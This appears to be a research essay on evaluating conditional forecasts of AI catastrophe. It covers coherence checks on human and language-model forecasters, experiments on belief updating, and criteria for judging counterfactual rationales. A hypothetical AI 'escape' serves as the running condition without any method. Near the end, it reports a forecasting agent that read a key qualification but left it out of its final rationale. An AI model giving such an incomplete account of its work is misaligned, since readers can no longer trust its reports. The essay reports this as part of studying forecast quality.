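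The closest coherent set of forecasts isn't always sensible. The forecaster who gave U 0.1% and c 5% also implied a 0.5% chance of both. The smallest change that makes these coherent moves the 0.1% and the 0.5% to 0.3% each. This lowers the forecast for U if c occurs to 6%. It also makes U impossible without c, which the forecaster probably never believed.

Later methods also give more weight to some people than to others. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013) gives more weight to people whose answers to related questions contradict one another less. This needs no record of past accuracy, so it could in principle work for questions that nobody will ever score. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang and colleagues, 2011) tested weighting on nearly half a million estimates that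 about 16,000 people made of events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than weighting everyone equally.

Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) distinguish two reasons why more coherent judgments might be more accurate. In some tasks, the correct answer comes from the rules of probability, as when people combine given pieces of information using Bayes' rule, so anyone who follows the rules gets closer to it. In other tasks, coherence is a sign that someone knows the subject. They found support for both explanations, but coherence weighting sometimes made the results less accurate, especially in its most biased forms.

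There is no formula for what happens after an AI escapes, so coherence in forecasts of AI risk would have to serve as a sign that the forecaster knows the subject. Coherence may be a poor sign of this among practised forecasters, who can learn to make their probabilities add up without learning anything about AI.

### Checking language models

Language models are easier to test than people because they will answer thousands of related questions without seeing their earlier answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used ten rules of probability to test models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The rules included the law of total probability and the conditional check, which defines a conditional forecast by P(c) × P(U | c) = P(c and U).

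Paleka and colleagues measure how badly a model breaks a rule by treating its probabilities as prices and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. The trader moves the prices to a consistent 45% and 55%, and a market maker pays for each move according to the log score. With a $1 subsidy, the trader gains about one cent whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of one cent or more as a failure.

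In the conditional check, the bet on U given c is off if c doesn't occur, as in de Finetti's account. Write x for P(c) × P(U | c) and y for the probability that the model gives directly to c and U together. The certain profit is then

−2 log(√(xy) + √((1 − x)(1 − y))).

This measure is also lenient when the condition is rare. Suppose a model's forecasts are 3% for c and 10% for U if c occurs. Its forecast for both together should then be 0.3%. If that forecast is 1.5% instead, which implies a 50% chance of U if c occurs, the trader's certain profit is still less than half a cent, so the model passes.

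Even so, the conditional check was a good guide to accuracy. Models that violated it more had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated less with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Violations of the law of total probability had even lower correlations, at 0.20 and −0.11. Measuring those violations with a statistical test instead raised the correlations to 0.77 on the first set of questions but only 0.06 on the second.

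Part of the reason may be that the law is easy to satisfy without thinking. As Paleka and colleagues note, a model that answers 50% to everything passes. So does anyone who ignores the condition and gives the same forecast for U on both branches. The conditional check would catch the model that always answers 50%, because it would put the chance of both events happening at 50% when its other answers imply 25%.

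The 0.92 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it is the highest of ten checks and comes from at most fifteen forecasters, several of which were the same model with and without written reasoning. It may also arise simply because better models are better at both arithmetic and forecasting. Most importantly, it is a correlation across whole models, so it doesn't show that a forecaster's coherent forecast about one branch is more likely to be right than its incoherent forecast about another.

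Potash (2026) made such a comparison in *Latent Coherence*, testing whether seven recent models obeyed the law of total probability. In one type of problem, a model saw several news sources' track records and their reports on some claim. In separate queries, it estimated how likely the claim was, how likely one source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if that source was careful and if it was careless. Every problem had a known correct answer. The most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed on average by less than 2 percentage points from what their other answers implied.

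Within every model, larger contradictions went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that some of this is unavoidable, because when two estimates of the same number are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Still, a contradiction can be a sign of an unreliable answer before anyone knows the right one. Potash used only problems where the main probabilities were between 10% and 90%, because coherence would otherwise have been too easy, but many of the conditions that matter most in an AI-risk tree have probabilities below 10%.

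Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equally large contradictions on average, but GLM's mostly depended on the wording, while many of Gemini's remained under all three wordings. The same test could be useful with people. A contradiction that disappears when the question is reworded was probably a slip, while one that persists may reflect a real conflict in the person's beliefs.

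### Which number should change?

Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's consistent prices. The new forecasts weren't reliably more accurate, although removing contradictions ought to improve accuracy if contradictions are a sign of error. The new forecasts did better on the rules used to correct them, but not reliably better on other rules.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success when they used the reasoning behind the forecasts. They had GPT-5.1 search the news and forecast nearly 1,600 questions, along with sets of logically related ones. Moving its answers to the closest coherent set improved its Brier score by 2.8%. An off-the-shelf language model removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. Yuan and colleagues then trained a small model to read all the forecasts in a set, with the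 reasoning for each, and resolve the conflicts. This improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. Without the written reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

Some of the gain may come from having more forecasts, since averaging ten separate runs on the same question improved the score by 6.6%. The questions involved opposites, sets of exclusive outcomes, and nested events such as winning an election by at least 1% or at least 5%. None were conditional, so the results are only indirect evidence about unrealised branches. They suggest, though, that the reasons behind two conflicting forecasts can help show which one to change.

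When a model's forecasts contradict each other, the numbers alone are a poor guide to which one is wrong. In the largest contradictions Potash examined, the figure implied by Gemini's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was more accurate on average. DeepSeek's errors came mainly from its probabilities for the condition, and less from its conditional forecasts. Always choosing the implied figure over the direct answer would therefore have helped Gemini and hurt the other two models.

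Forecasters can also avoid contradictions by design. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to a commercial AI forecasting service, describes a system that forecasts both branches together to keep them coherent. This makes coherence less useful to a judge, because the branches would be coherent even if the system had no information about the subject.

Even without any such help, people can be coherent and still disagree sharply about a branch. Suppose two forecasters both give U 3.6% and an escape 20%. One puts U at 10% if a system escapes and 2% if none does. The other puts it at 2% and 4%, perhaps expecting an escape to frighten governments into acting. Both sets of numbers satisfy the law of total probability. If the right answers were 30% and 15%, both forecasters would be badly wrong on both branches, and checking their arithmetic would not reveal it.

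## Do people come to believe what their conditional forecasts said they would?

If an AI system escapes in 2034, nobody will be able to score the two forecasters' forecasts of 10% and 2% until 2100. But someone could ask them that week how likely they now think extinction is. If the one who had said 10% now says 3%, either the 10% was a poor guide to what they would believe after an escape, or they have also learned something besides the escape.

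Bayesian probability theory supplies the usual standard for this comparison. As Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) state it in *Updating*, if someone learns that c is true and nothing else relevant, their new probability for U should equal their earlier P(U | c).

One argument for this rule is that anyone who plans to break it will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives an escape a 20% chance and gives U a 10% chance if an escape happens, but will lower that 10% to 5% on hearing of one. A bookmaker who knows this sells them a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if U happens and is refunded if no system escapes. If one does escape, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 5 cents, which the forecaster now thinks is fair, and the forecaster loses 5 cents. The bookmaker also sells them, at the start, a second ticket that pays 5 cents if a system escapes.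 Its fair price is 1 cent, given the 20% chance. The second ticket's payout covers the loss on the first, so the forecaster ends up 1 cent poorer whether or not a system escapes. McNamara and Zhang (2024), in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, argue that the standard version of this argument relies on a hidden assumption, and that without it the argument supports the rule only in special cases. Psychologists and economists still use the rule as their benchmark.

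### What else the news brings

Outside a laboratory, people who learn that c is true almost always learn something else too. The forecaster who says 10% may think that three-quarters of escapes would end quietly, with a 6% risk of extinction, and that in the other quarter the system would attack something, with a 22% risk. The average is 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 22% = 10%. If a system escapes, the forecaster will probably find out within days which kind of escape it was, and should then believe 6% or 22%. A judge who heard "6%" would be wrong to conclude that the original 10% was exaggerated.

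A forecaster's beliefs can also change for reasons unrelated to the condition. By 2034 there may be a treaty or a much better way of controlling AI systems, or the forecaster may have thought harder about the subject. A single mismatch therefore proves little. But if someone's later probabilities are consistently lower than their conditional forecasts across dozens of unrelated conditions, other news becomes a less convincing explanation, because it should raise their probabilities about as often as it lowers them.

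### Cards and elections

Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling exactly what people learn. Zhao and colleagues showed forty Princeton undergraduates decks of 20 cards, too quickly to count. Each card showed a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. A student then drew a card without looking at it. For half the students, the experimenter uncovered part of the card, revealing a dog, for example, and asked how likely the square was to be green. The other students saw none of the card and answered the same question supposing that it showed a dog.

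The students who learned about the card were off by 9 percentage points on average, and those who only supposed were off by 16. In a second experiment, with forty new students and more lopsided decks, the errors were 13 and 21 points. In each experiment, the learner was more accurate in 16 of the 20 matched pairs. The supposers' answers were further from 50% than the learners' in the first experiment and closer to it in the second, so the supposers didn't consistently react too weakly.

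The third experiment was more like forecasting. Sixty students answered questions about the 1992 American presidential election, which took place around the time they were born, in 20 states whose results were hard to guess. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won a certain state, then estimated the chance that he had the same result in another. A second group only supposed the result in the first state, and a control group heard nothing about it.

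| Group | Average probability | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Heard nothing about it | 51% | 0.29 |

The supposers answered almost as if they had been told nothing, and their penalty of 0.25 is what someone would get by answering 50% every time. The two states had gone the same way in 60% of the pairs. Learners gave an average of 72% when the states had gone the same way and 50% when they hadn't, so learning one result also helped them judge which states went the same way. Supposers averaged 55% and 48%.

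Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students who did the supposing may have lacked imagination. They ask readers to picture lions roaming the neighbourhood and say what else they would then believe. An escaped AI system is probably at least as hard to picture. But each group had only 20 students. Different students did the supposing and the learning, so the experiment doesn't show anyone departing from their own forecast.

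### Two bags of balls

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024), a working paper, reports a larger experiment with 450 people in the UK, who could win a £2 bonus for accurate answers. A computer picked one of two bags at random and drew a ball from it. For example, if 70% of the balls in bag A and 30% of those in bag B are blue, a blue ball makes it 70% likely that the computer picked bag A. Each person played ten rounds with different bags.

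A third of the participants saw the ball before answering. Another third had to imagine it was a particular colour, and the rest gave an answer for each colour in advance. The table compares their answers with the correct ones, in percentage points.

| Task | Average error | Extra error, symmetric bags | Extra error, asymmetric bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the ball | 7.2 | – | – |
| Imagine both colours | 9.6 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
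| Imagine one colour | 11.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

Imagining both colours increased the average error by a third, and imagining only one increased it by more than half. Of the 38 economists whom Aina and colleagues consulted beforehand, only one predicted that people would do worse when they imagined both colours, and 14 thought they would do better.

People also drew too little from the evidence. To measure this, Aina and colleagues used the formula

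P(A | ball) / P(B | ball) = [P(ball | A) / P(ball | B)]^α,

where α is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and lower for someone who underreacts. The estimate was 0.76 for people who saw the ball, 0.70 for those who imagined both colours and 0.63 for those who imagined one. If the bags are 85% and 15% blue, the correct answer after a blue ball is 85%, and these values of α would give 79%, 77% and 75%. Only the fall from 0.76 to 0.63 was statistically significant.

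Bags are symmetric if a blue ball is as strong a sign of one bag as an orange ball is of the other, as when 70% of the balls in one bag are blue and 30% in the other. Imagining both colours did no clear harm with symmetric bags, since the 1.0 in the table could easily be chance. Asymmetric bags are harder. If 95% of the balls in one bag are blue and 30% in the other, a blue ball makes the first bag 76% likely, but an orange ball makes the second 93% likely. People who imagined both colours tended to respond as if blue and orange were equally strong evidence.

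The conditions in AI-risk trees are mostly asymmetric. In the original escape example, an escape raises the forecast from 3.6% to 10%, while no escape lowers it only to 2%. Crux values depend on how much forecasters say they would update, so the values are too low if the forecasters McCaslin and colleagues surveyed underreacted to imagined events as these participants did.

The comparison is imperfect because an imagined answer counted towards the bonus only if the computer drew that colour, so people had less reason to take care over it, as they do with unlikely branches. Aina and colleagues found no evidence that this affected attention. Practice didn't remove the problem. The average error grew by 0.4 points a round among people who imagined one colour, but shrank by 0.3 points among those who imagined both.

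Underreaction could also come from stopping too early in a chain of reasoning. Spiegler (2026), in *limited belief propagation*, describes a model, built with Andrew Ellis, in which people take fewer steps of inference from something they haven't observed than from something they have. Someone who imagines an escape may see that it would alarm governments but not ask what alarmed governments would do, a question they would probably ask after a real escape.

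### A condition that came true early

In 2025, an AI-related condition turned out to be true almost as soon as forecasters had considered it. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

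Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done this by April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while the virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialties. o3 beat 94% of them.

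If the experts had learned this and nothing else, their median should have risen to about 1.5%. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asked the same panel again. The nearest evidence is a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, which Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

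Several things could explain the gap between 1.5% and 0.3%. The respondents were different people, and some may not have known about o3's result. Others may have expected safeguards to keep the risk low. In a related scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the earlier panel's median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

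The condition itself may also have been a problem. Someone who expects an AI to pass the test in the 2030s probably pictures one that is also far more capable in other ways. When o3 passed in 2025, that was partly a sign that the test was easier for AI than people had thought. So 1.5% might have been reasonable when the experts gave it, and 0.3% reasonable afterwards.

Parry and colleagues also surveyed the same people before and after the results of a trial came out. In the trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory work of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models. The median forecaster had expected 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with language models.

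Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 had lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 hadn't changed it and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters had also said how various results would affect their view of the risk. The published figures are for a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. The real trial's disappointing result should therefore have made the forecasters less worried, and on the whole it did. But the hypothetical trial was set in a different year from the real one, and medians don't show whether any particular forecaster's view changed as much as they had said it would. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by the second survey,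 so the result was not their only new information.

Older evidence suggests that experts often change their beliefs less than they should when events surprise them. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a blog post by Jason Collins summarizing Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts, reports that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribed. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, changed theirs by 19% of that amount, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. If the rule required lowering a probability from 60% to 30%, a typical fox would lower it to about 42% and a typical hedgehog to about 54%.

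In the election experiment, by contrast, people who learned a fact changed their forecasts more than people who supposed it. This may be because the students had no theory about swing states to defend, while Tetlock's experts had built careers on theirs. Whatever the reason, a judge can't correct everyone's conditional forecasts by the same factor, since some people will react more strongly than they said they would and others less.

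### How language models revise forecasts

Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without a piece of news, and its first answer won't affect its second. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, did this with 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, drawn from 203 Metaculus questions. The models tended to revise their forecasts less than Metaculus' human forecasters did, and their revisions were inconsistent. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's best. The study also compared them with a human crowd, not with the forecasts each model would have made if asked to suppose the news was true.

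Even an ideal reasoner can respond differently to assuming something than to seeing evidence for it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows this with coin tosses. Someone who starts with no opinion about a coin and sees seven heads in ten tosses should give the next toss a 67% chance of heads. If the next ten tosses include only two heads, that should fall to 45%. But someone told to assume a 70% chance of heads should stay at 70% whatever happens. Similarly, a model that reads a news report of an escape may reasonably change its forecast less than one told to assume an escape, because the report could be wrong.

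Models also have trouble combining evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests whether two findings together multiply a model's odds by the product of their separate effects. For Qwen3 with its written reasoning switched off, the discrepancy was about 7.5 decibans, a factor of nearly six in the odds, which is enough to move a probability from 50% to 85%. Further training reduced the discrepancy, but better forecasts overall didn't always come with more consistent updating.

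Multiplying the effects can also go wrong, because reports often repeat the same information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an explicit Bayesian method that raises each search result's effect on the odds to the power 0.35, so a result that would have doubled the odds multiplies them by only 1.27. Without such a correction, people who read twenty articles about one escape could easily count the same information many times and end up well above their conditional forecasts, despite learning little more than c.

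None of this work directly compares a model's conditional forecast with its belief after news that the condition has come true. A researcher could make this comparison even for conditions that never occur, by writing a realistic report of an escape and giving it to a model that cannot check it. Even if the forecast and the later belief matched, both could be wrong.

### Asking again in 2030

McCaslin and colleagues propose asking their forecasters again once the questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether the forecasters' views change as they expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. If it does, researchers can also ask those experts whether they now put the chance at 10%.

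Researchers should ask what people believe now before reminding them of their earlier answer, because people may repeat an old number to seem consistent. They should also ask what else has changed people's minds since then, so that they don't confuse the effect of one condition with the effect of seven years of news about AI.

A follow-up could give some indirect evidence about a branch that didn't occur. The superforecaster who said they would go from 0.1% to 10% if AI systems restricted many people's lives gave that event a 0.5% chance. By the law of total probability, their forecast should drop to about 0.05% if 2030 passes without it. If they still say 0.1%, and nothing else has made them more worried, they probably didn't really believe the 10%.

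This check works only when the forecaster has put a large share of the total risk of U on the branch where c occurs. Someone who gives U a 4% chance, c a 3% chance, and U a 10% chance if c occurs should lower their forecast for U only to 3.8% when c doesn't occur. That change is too small to distinguish from the effects of everything else that happens by 2030.

Repeated surveys are more useful for learning how far to trust a person's stated updates in general. If a forecaster said how they would react to twenty events and then reacted that way to the six that happened, a judge has some reason to believe what they said about the other fourteen. That reason is weaker if the six were ordinary events, such as a model passing a test, and the fourteen include an AI escape or a million deaths.

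A forecaster who predicts their own reactions perfectly may still be wrong about the world. After an escape, the two forecasters might give probabilities of 10% and 2%, matching their conditional forecasts. Both would have met the Bayesian standard, but their estimates of the danger would still differ by a factor of five.

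## Can a reader of the rationale tell sound reasoning from unsound?

Someone has to read the rationales to find out whether the forecasters who say 10% and 2% after an escape have good reasons. This is possible even when the condition never occurs, as long as somebody keeps the text. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) still displays annulled questions, along with the reasoning that three AI forecasting systems supplied.

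Historians face the same task when they argue about what would have happened. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such arguments. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), Virmajoki thinks that, with some adjustments, the six capture the core of good counterfactual reasoning. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), Lebow finds many such criteria unrealistic and too restrictive.

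### A treaty that never came

To see how the criteria work, suppose that in 2024 a forecaster considered what would follow a major AI incident before 2027. The forecaster gave a 70% chance that the United States and China would ratify a treaty with binding limits on AI within three years of it. No such incident happened. The invented rationale reads:

> Disasters lead to treaties, as when governments adopted two nuclear conventions five months after Chernobyl. A major AI incident would alarm the public as much as Chernobyl did (90%). The two governments, which had been racing each other, would both decide that a treaty was in their interest (80%). They would agree on limits, because inspectors can easily watch a few large data centres (70%), and would ratify the treaty in time (80%).

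Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Tetlock and Belkin's first criterion is clarity, which means specifying the condition and the outcome and changing one cause at a time. "A major AI incident" is too vague a condition, because it covers both a hospital system that gives thousands of patients the wrong dose and an AI that escapes and attacks a power grid. In a similar example from Virmajoki, whether Virmajoki would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen depends on why there was none. The answer is yes if the children had finished the oatmeal, but probably not if nobody had been shopping. Virmajoki prefers to imagine that the oatmeal simply vanishes, which is the interventional reading. But a forecaster answering the ordinary question has to weigh the likely ways an incident could come about, so a good rationale names them.

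The steps from condition to outcome must also be consistent with each other and with the condition. Philosophers call this cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century, partly by assuming that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that if inventors were going to produce cars 50 years early, they ought to have produced railways too. To take Lebow's example, if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he might well have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba. But a president that hawkish might also have sent American troops to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

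The treaty rationale has a flaw of this kind. The forecaster expects agreement because inspectors can watch a few large data centres. If the incident involved an AI that escaped and ran on thousands of rented computers, both governments would have learned that watching the large data centres isn't enough.

The criterion of minimal rewriting favours conditions that change as few well-established facts as possible, and is meant to exclude cases like Napoleon having missiles. In forecasting, the question writer usually picks the condition, so the forecaster isn't to blame if it is far-fetched. Virmajoki doesn't rule out all far-fetched conditions, but accepts that they are harder to evaluate because there may be nothing to compare them with. An AI incident before 2027 might have needed only one failed safeguard at one company. If the forecaster imagined a world where AI systems already ran most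 power grids by 2025, much more history would have to change, and evidence from the actual world would be less relevant.

Tetlock and Belkin also ask that the links fit well-established theory. This is hard in politics, where Lebow thinks fifty years of research have produced no established laws. Scholars who think states mainly seek power would doubt that either country would accept limits on a technology with military uses. Those who stress the gains from cooperation would find a treaty more plausible. A reader can fairly criticise the forecaster for ignoring the military objection, but not for rejecting it.

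Statistical consistency is easier to check. The forecaster cites one disaster, Chernobyl, and the conventions that followed it only require countries to report nuclear accidents and help each other deal with them, not to limit reactors. None of the Bhopal gas leak in 1984, the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the Covid pandemic led to a new binding global treaty within three years. On this record, 70% looks much too high. Base rates can also be strong evidence about events that never happened. Econlib (2015) published an argument that the Russian Civil War would probably not have happened if Lenin had died in 1917, because coups like his are so rare that no other party seems to have seriously considered one.

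But the choice of cases can also be biased. Lebow cites research on American writing about Iran that found supposed base rates often reflected ideology. Someone who wanted a higher number for the treaty could point to the Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole.

The forecaster's own numbers don't support 70% either, since multiplying the four links gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.40. The forecaster could still defend 70% by describing other routes to a treaty that supply the missing 30 percentage points. Lebow warns that long chains quickly become improbable, since five steps with a 50% chance each give only 3%. In Lebow's five-step example, a longer life for Mozart prevents the Holocaust. Mozart's survival is one of the steps, but a conditional forecast takes its condition for granted, so a reader should leave that step out,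 which raises the figure to 6%.

The last criterion, projectability, requires that the links in the reasoning have implications that can be tested in other cases. If public alarm pushes governments to adopt binding limits, smaller AI incidents should have produced smaller steps in that direction. This may be the most useful of the six criteria when a forecast's condition never occurs, because the evidence can come from events that did happen.

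### Reviewers have theories too

Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought could come up with its own favourite counterfactuals. Lebow reports that scholars of the Soviet Union did this during the Cold War, and that neither of the main rival accounts of Soviet behaviour was specific enough for evidence to refute it.

Tetlock also found this bias in experiments. In work published in 1998, he asked professional observers of world politics about moments when history had nearly gone another way. They tended to reject these near misses when accepting them would have undermined their preferred account of the past. But when one of their own conditional forecasts had failed, they readily said that the predicted outcome had almost happened. Both habits were stronger among experts who liked simple, settled answers. In related work, he described imaginary discoveries in the Soviet archives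 to specialists, who found more fault with the research when its results contradicted their views.

The wording of a question can influence experts as well. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent ending became impossible. These are logically the same moment, but the experts placed the second substantially later, even though the two questions appeared almost side by side.

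A reader who already thinks AI is very dangerous may accept a weak argument for a 10% risk and pick apart an equally weak one for 2%. To guard against this, the forecaster's number can be hidden until the reader has judged each step of the argument. The reader can also be asked separately how likely the outcome is to happen and how likely it is not to. If a reader gives a treaty a 60% chance after an incident, and later gives a 65% chance that every attempt at a treaty would fail, the two answers add up to more than 100%, so the reader is responding partly to the wording.

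### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasting tournaments collect thousands of rationales for questions that are later scored, so researchers can look for features of the rationales that correlate with accuracy. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used data from a decade of geopolitical tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The forecasters ranged from paid online workers to superforecasters.

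A 2019 forecasting question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch had been in 2017. The second forecaster used a comparison class, a set of similar cases that suggests how often such events happen.

Karvetski and colleagues used software to score the language of the first rationale each person wrote on each question, then compared each person's average scores with their accuracy. The best forecasters used more comparison classes and wrote more about the past. They also showed more "dialectical complexity", meaning that they weighed conflicting views instead of only giving reasons for one side. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, made people's rationales more like those of superforecasters.

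The software that detects comparison classes was trained on pairs of rationales for 100 questions, and it gives weight to words such as "year", "average" and "than". It can't detect whether the cases are comparable. Our treaty forecaster could probably raise the score by mentioning the average number of treaties signed each year, even though that average wouldn't help with the forecast.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch gave several AI agents 1,417 questions from October 2025. The agents researched the questions in an archive of about 16 million web pages saved at the time, so they couldn't see what happened next. Because the forecasters were AI agents, the researchers could examine the whole reasoning process, and they recorded the agents' searches, the pages they read and their intermediate thoughts.

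Liptay and colleagues also built a more accurate system. They then had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rank ten themes in each rationale by prominence. The table shows the Brier scores and how often some of these themes ranked in the top three.

| | FutureSearch's system | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| How the forecast could be wrong | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
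| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Unlikely shocks | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Comparison classes | 38.9% | 34.1% | 36.5% | 24.4% |
| Searching for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |

FutureSearch's system put far more emphasis than Gemini on how its own forecast could be wrong. The two differed little in their use of comparison classes, which distinguished the best human forecasters.

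Some of these differences may come from the format, since the system's rationales had a structure the others lacked. Human experts thought this structure made the comparison on information search unrealistic. If the format keeps one theme out of the top three, another takes its place. The system's accuracy may also come more from techniques such as averaging several runs than from anything in its rationales.

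Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of the forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the ordinary agents. Liptay and colleagues had picked the forecasts that scored worst, either outright or compared with FutureSearch's system. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of them, counting only errors that the agent repeated on a second run. So even among the agent's worst forecasts, experts identified no such error in more than four in five. Many of these were probably sensible forecasts of events that happened to go the other way.

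One of the 24 errors concerned a strike by Nigerian university lecturers. The agent gave a 72% chance of a new nationwide strike, relying heavily on a union leader's threat that the next one would be total. FutureSearch's system gave it 30%, and there was no strike. The leader had also said that the union would meet before deciding. The record of the agent's work shows that it read this qualification but left it out of its final rationale, so someone who read only the rationale would not have known about it.

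### Does the pattern hold where nobody keeps score?

To apply these findings to an unrealised branch, a reader has to assume that the features associated with accuracy on scored questions are also associated with it on unscored ones. The scored questions in both studies were mostly about politics and economics, and they resolved within about a year. The questions in an AI-risk tree are about what would happen decades from now after something unprecedented.

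That difference could make relying on base rates, usually a good habit, a bad one. One error the expert reviewers found was relying on a base rate after something had disrupted the process that produced it. Many conditions in AI-risk trees are disruptions of this sort. The record of well-behaved AI systems is useful evidence before an escape, but a forecaster who still relies on it after one may be making the same mistake.

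Tournament rationales also tend to be written quickly. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* explains that tournaments need many questions to identify the best forecasters, which makes it hard to spend ten hours on any of them. Karvetski and colleagues included rationales as short as ten words. The features that distinguish good rationales of that length may not help a reader judge a ten-page argument about extinction.

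These results also describe forecasters rather than individual forecasts. Someone who usually cites comparison classes tends to be more accurate, but that doesn't show that a particular forecast is better because it cites one. If organisers rewarded such features, forecasters could add them without changing how they think.

The same caution applies to theories. According to *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), a scholar's forecasting skill is weak evidence about whether the scholar's preferred theory is true. If a good forecaster explains the treaty branch with a theory of public alarm, readers have some reason to trust that person's forecasts, but they still need separate evidence for the theory.

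Liptay and colleagues suggest adding conditional questions to a future version of their test. That would at least show whether the same features correlate with accuracy on conditional questions whose conditions come true.

### Testing a rationale after its condition fails

Even if a forecast's condition never occurs, a reader can still check many of the claims behind the forecast. In the treaty example, a reader can look up what the Chernobyl conventions require and, by 2027, see whether the most capable AI systems still depend on a few large data centres. If they don't, the main reason for the forecaster's 70% probability of agreement on limits is gone.

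Evidence can also discredit a counterfactual that people have believed for years. After the Cuban missile crisis, former officials and many scholars maintained that the Soviet leader Khrushchev would never have sent the missiles if Kennedy had been firmer in earlier confrontations. Nobody could rerun those confrontations, but according to Lebow, evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era suggests that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop the ships. Khrushchev might still have acted differently toward a firmer president, but not for the reason those officials gave.

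In *Predicting the Past* (2025), Gill, Trachtenberg, Tetlock and colleagues want historians to set up such tests deliberately. A historian would write down what unseen evidence should contain if an interpretation is right, state a level of confidence, and check the prediction when the evidence becomes available. Gill and colleagues call this "retrodiction". For example, many British government papers stay closed for twenty years, so historians know they exist before anyone outside government can read them.

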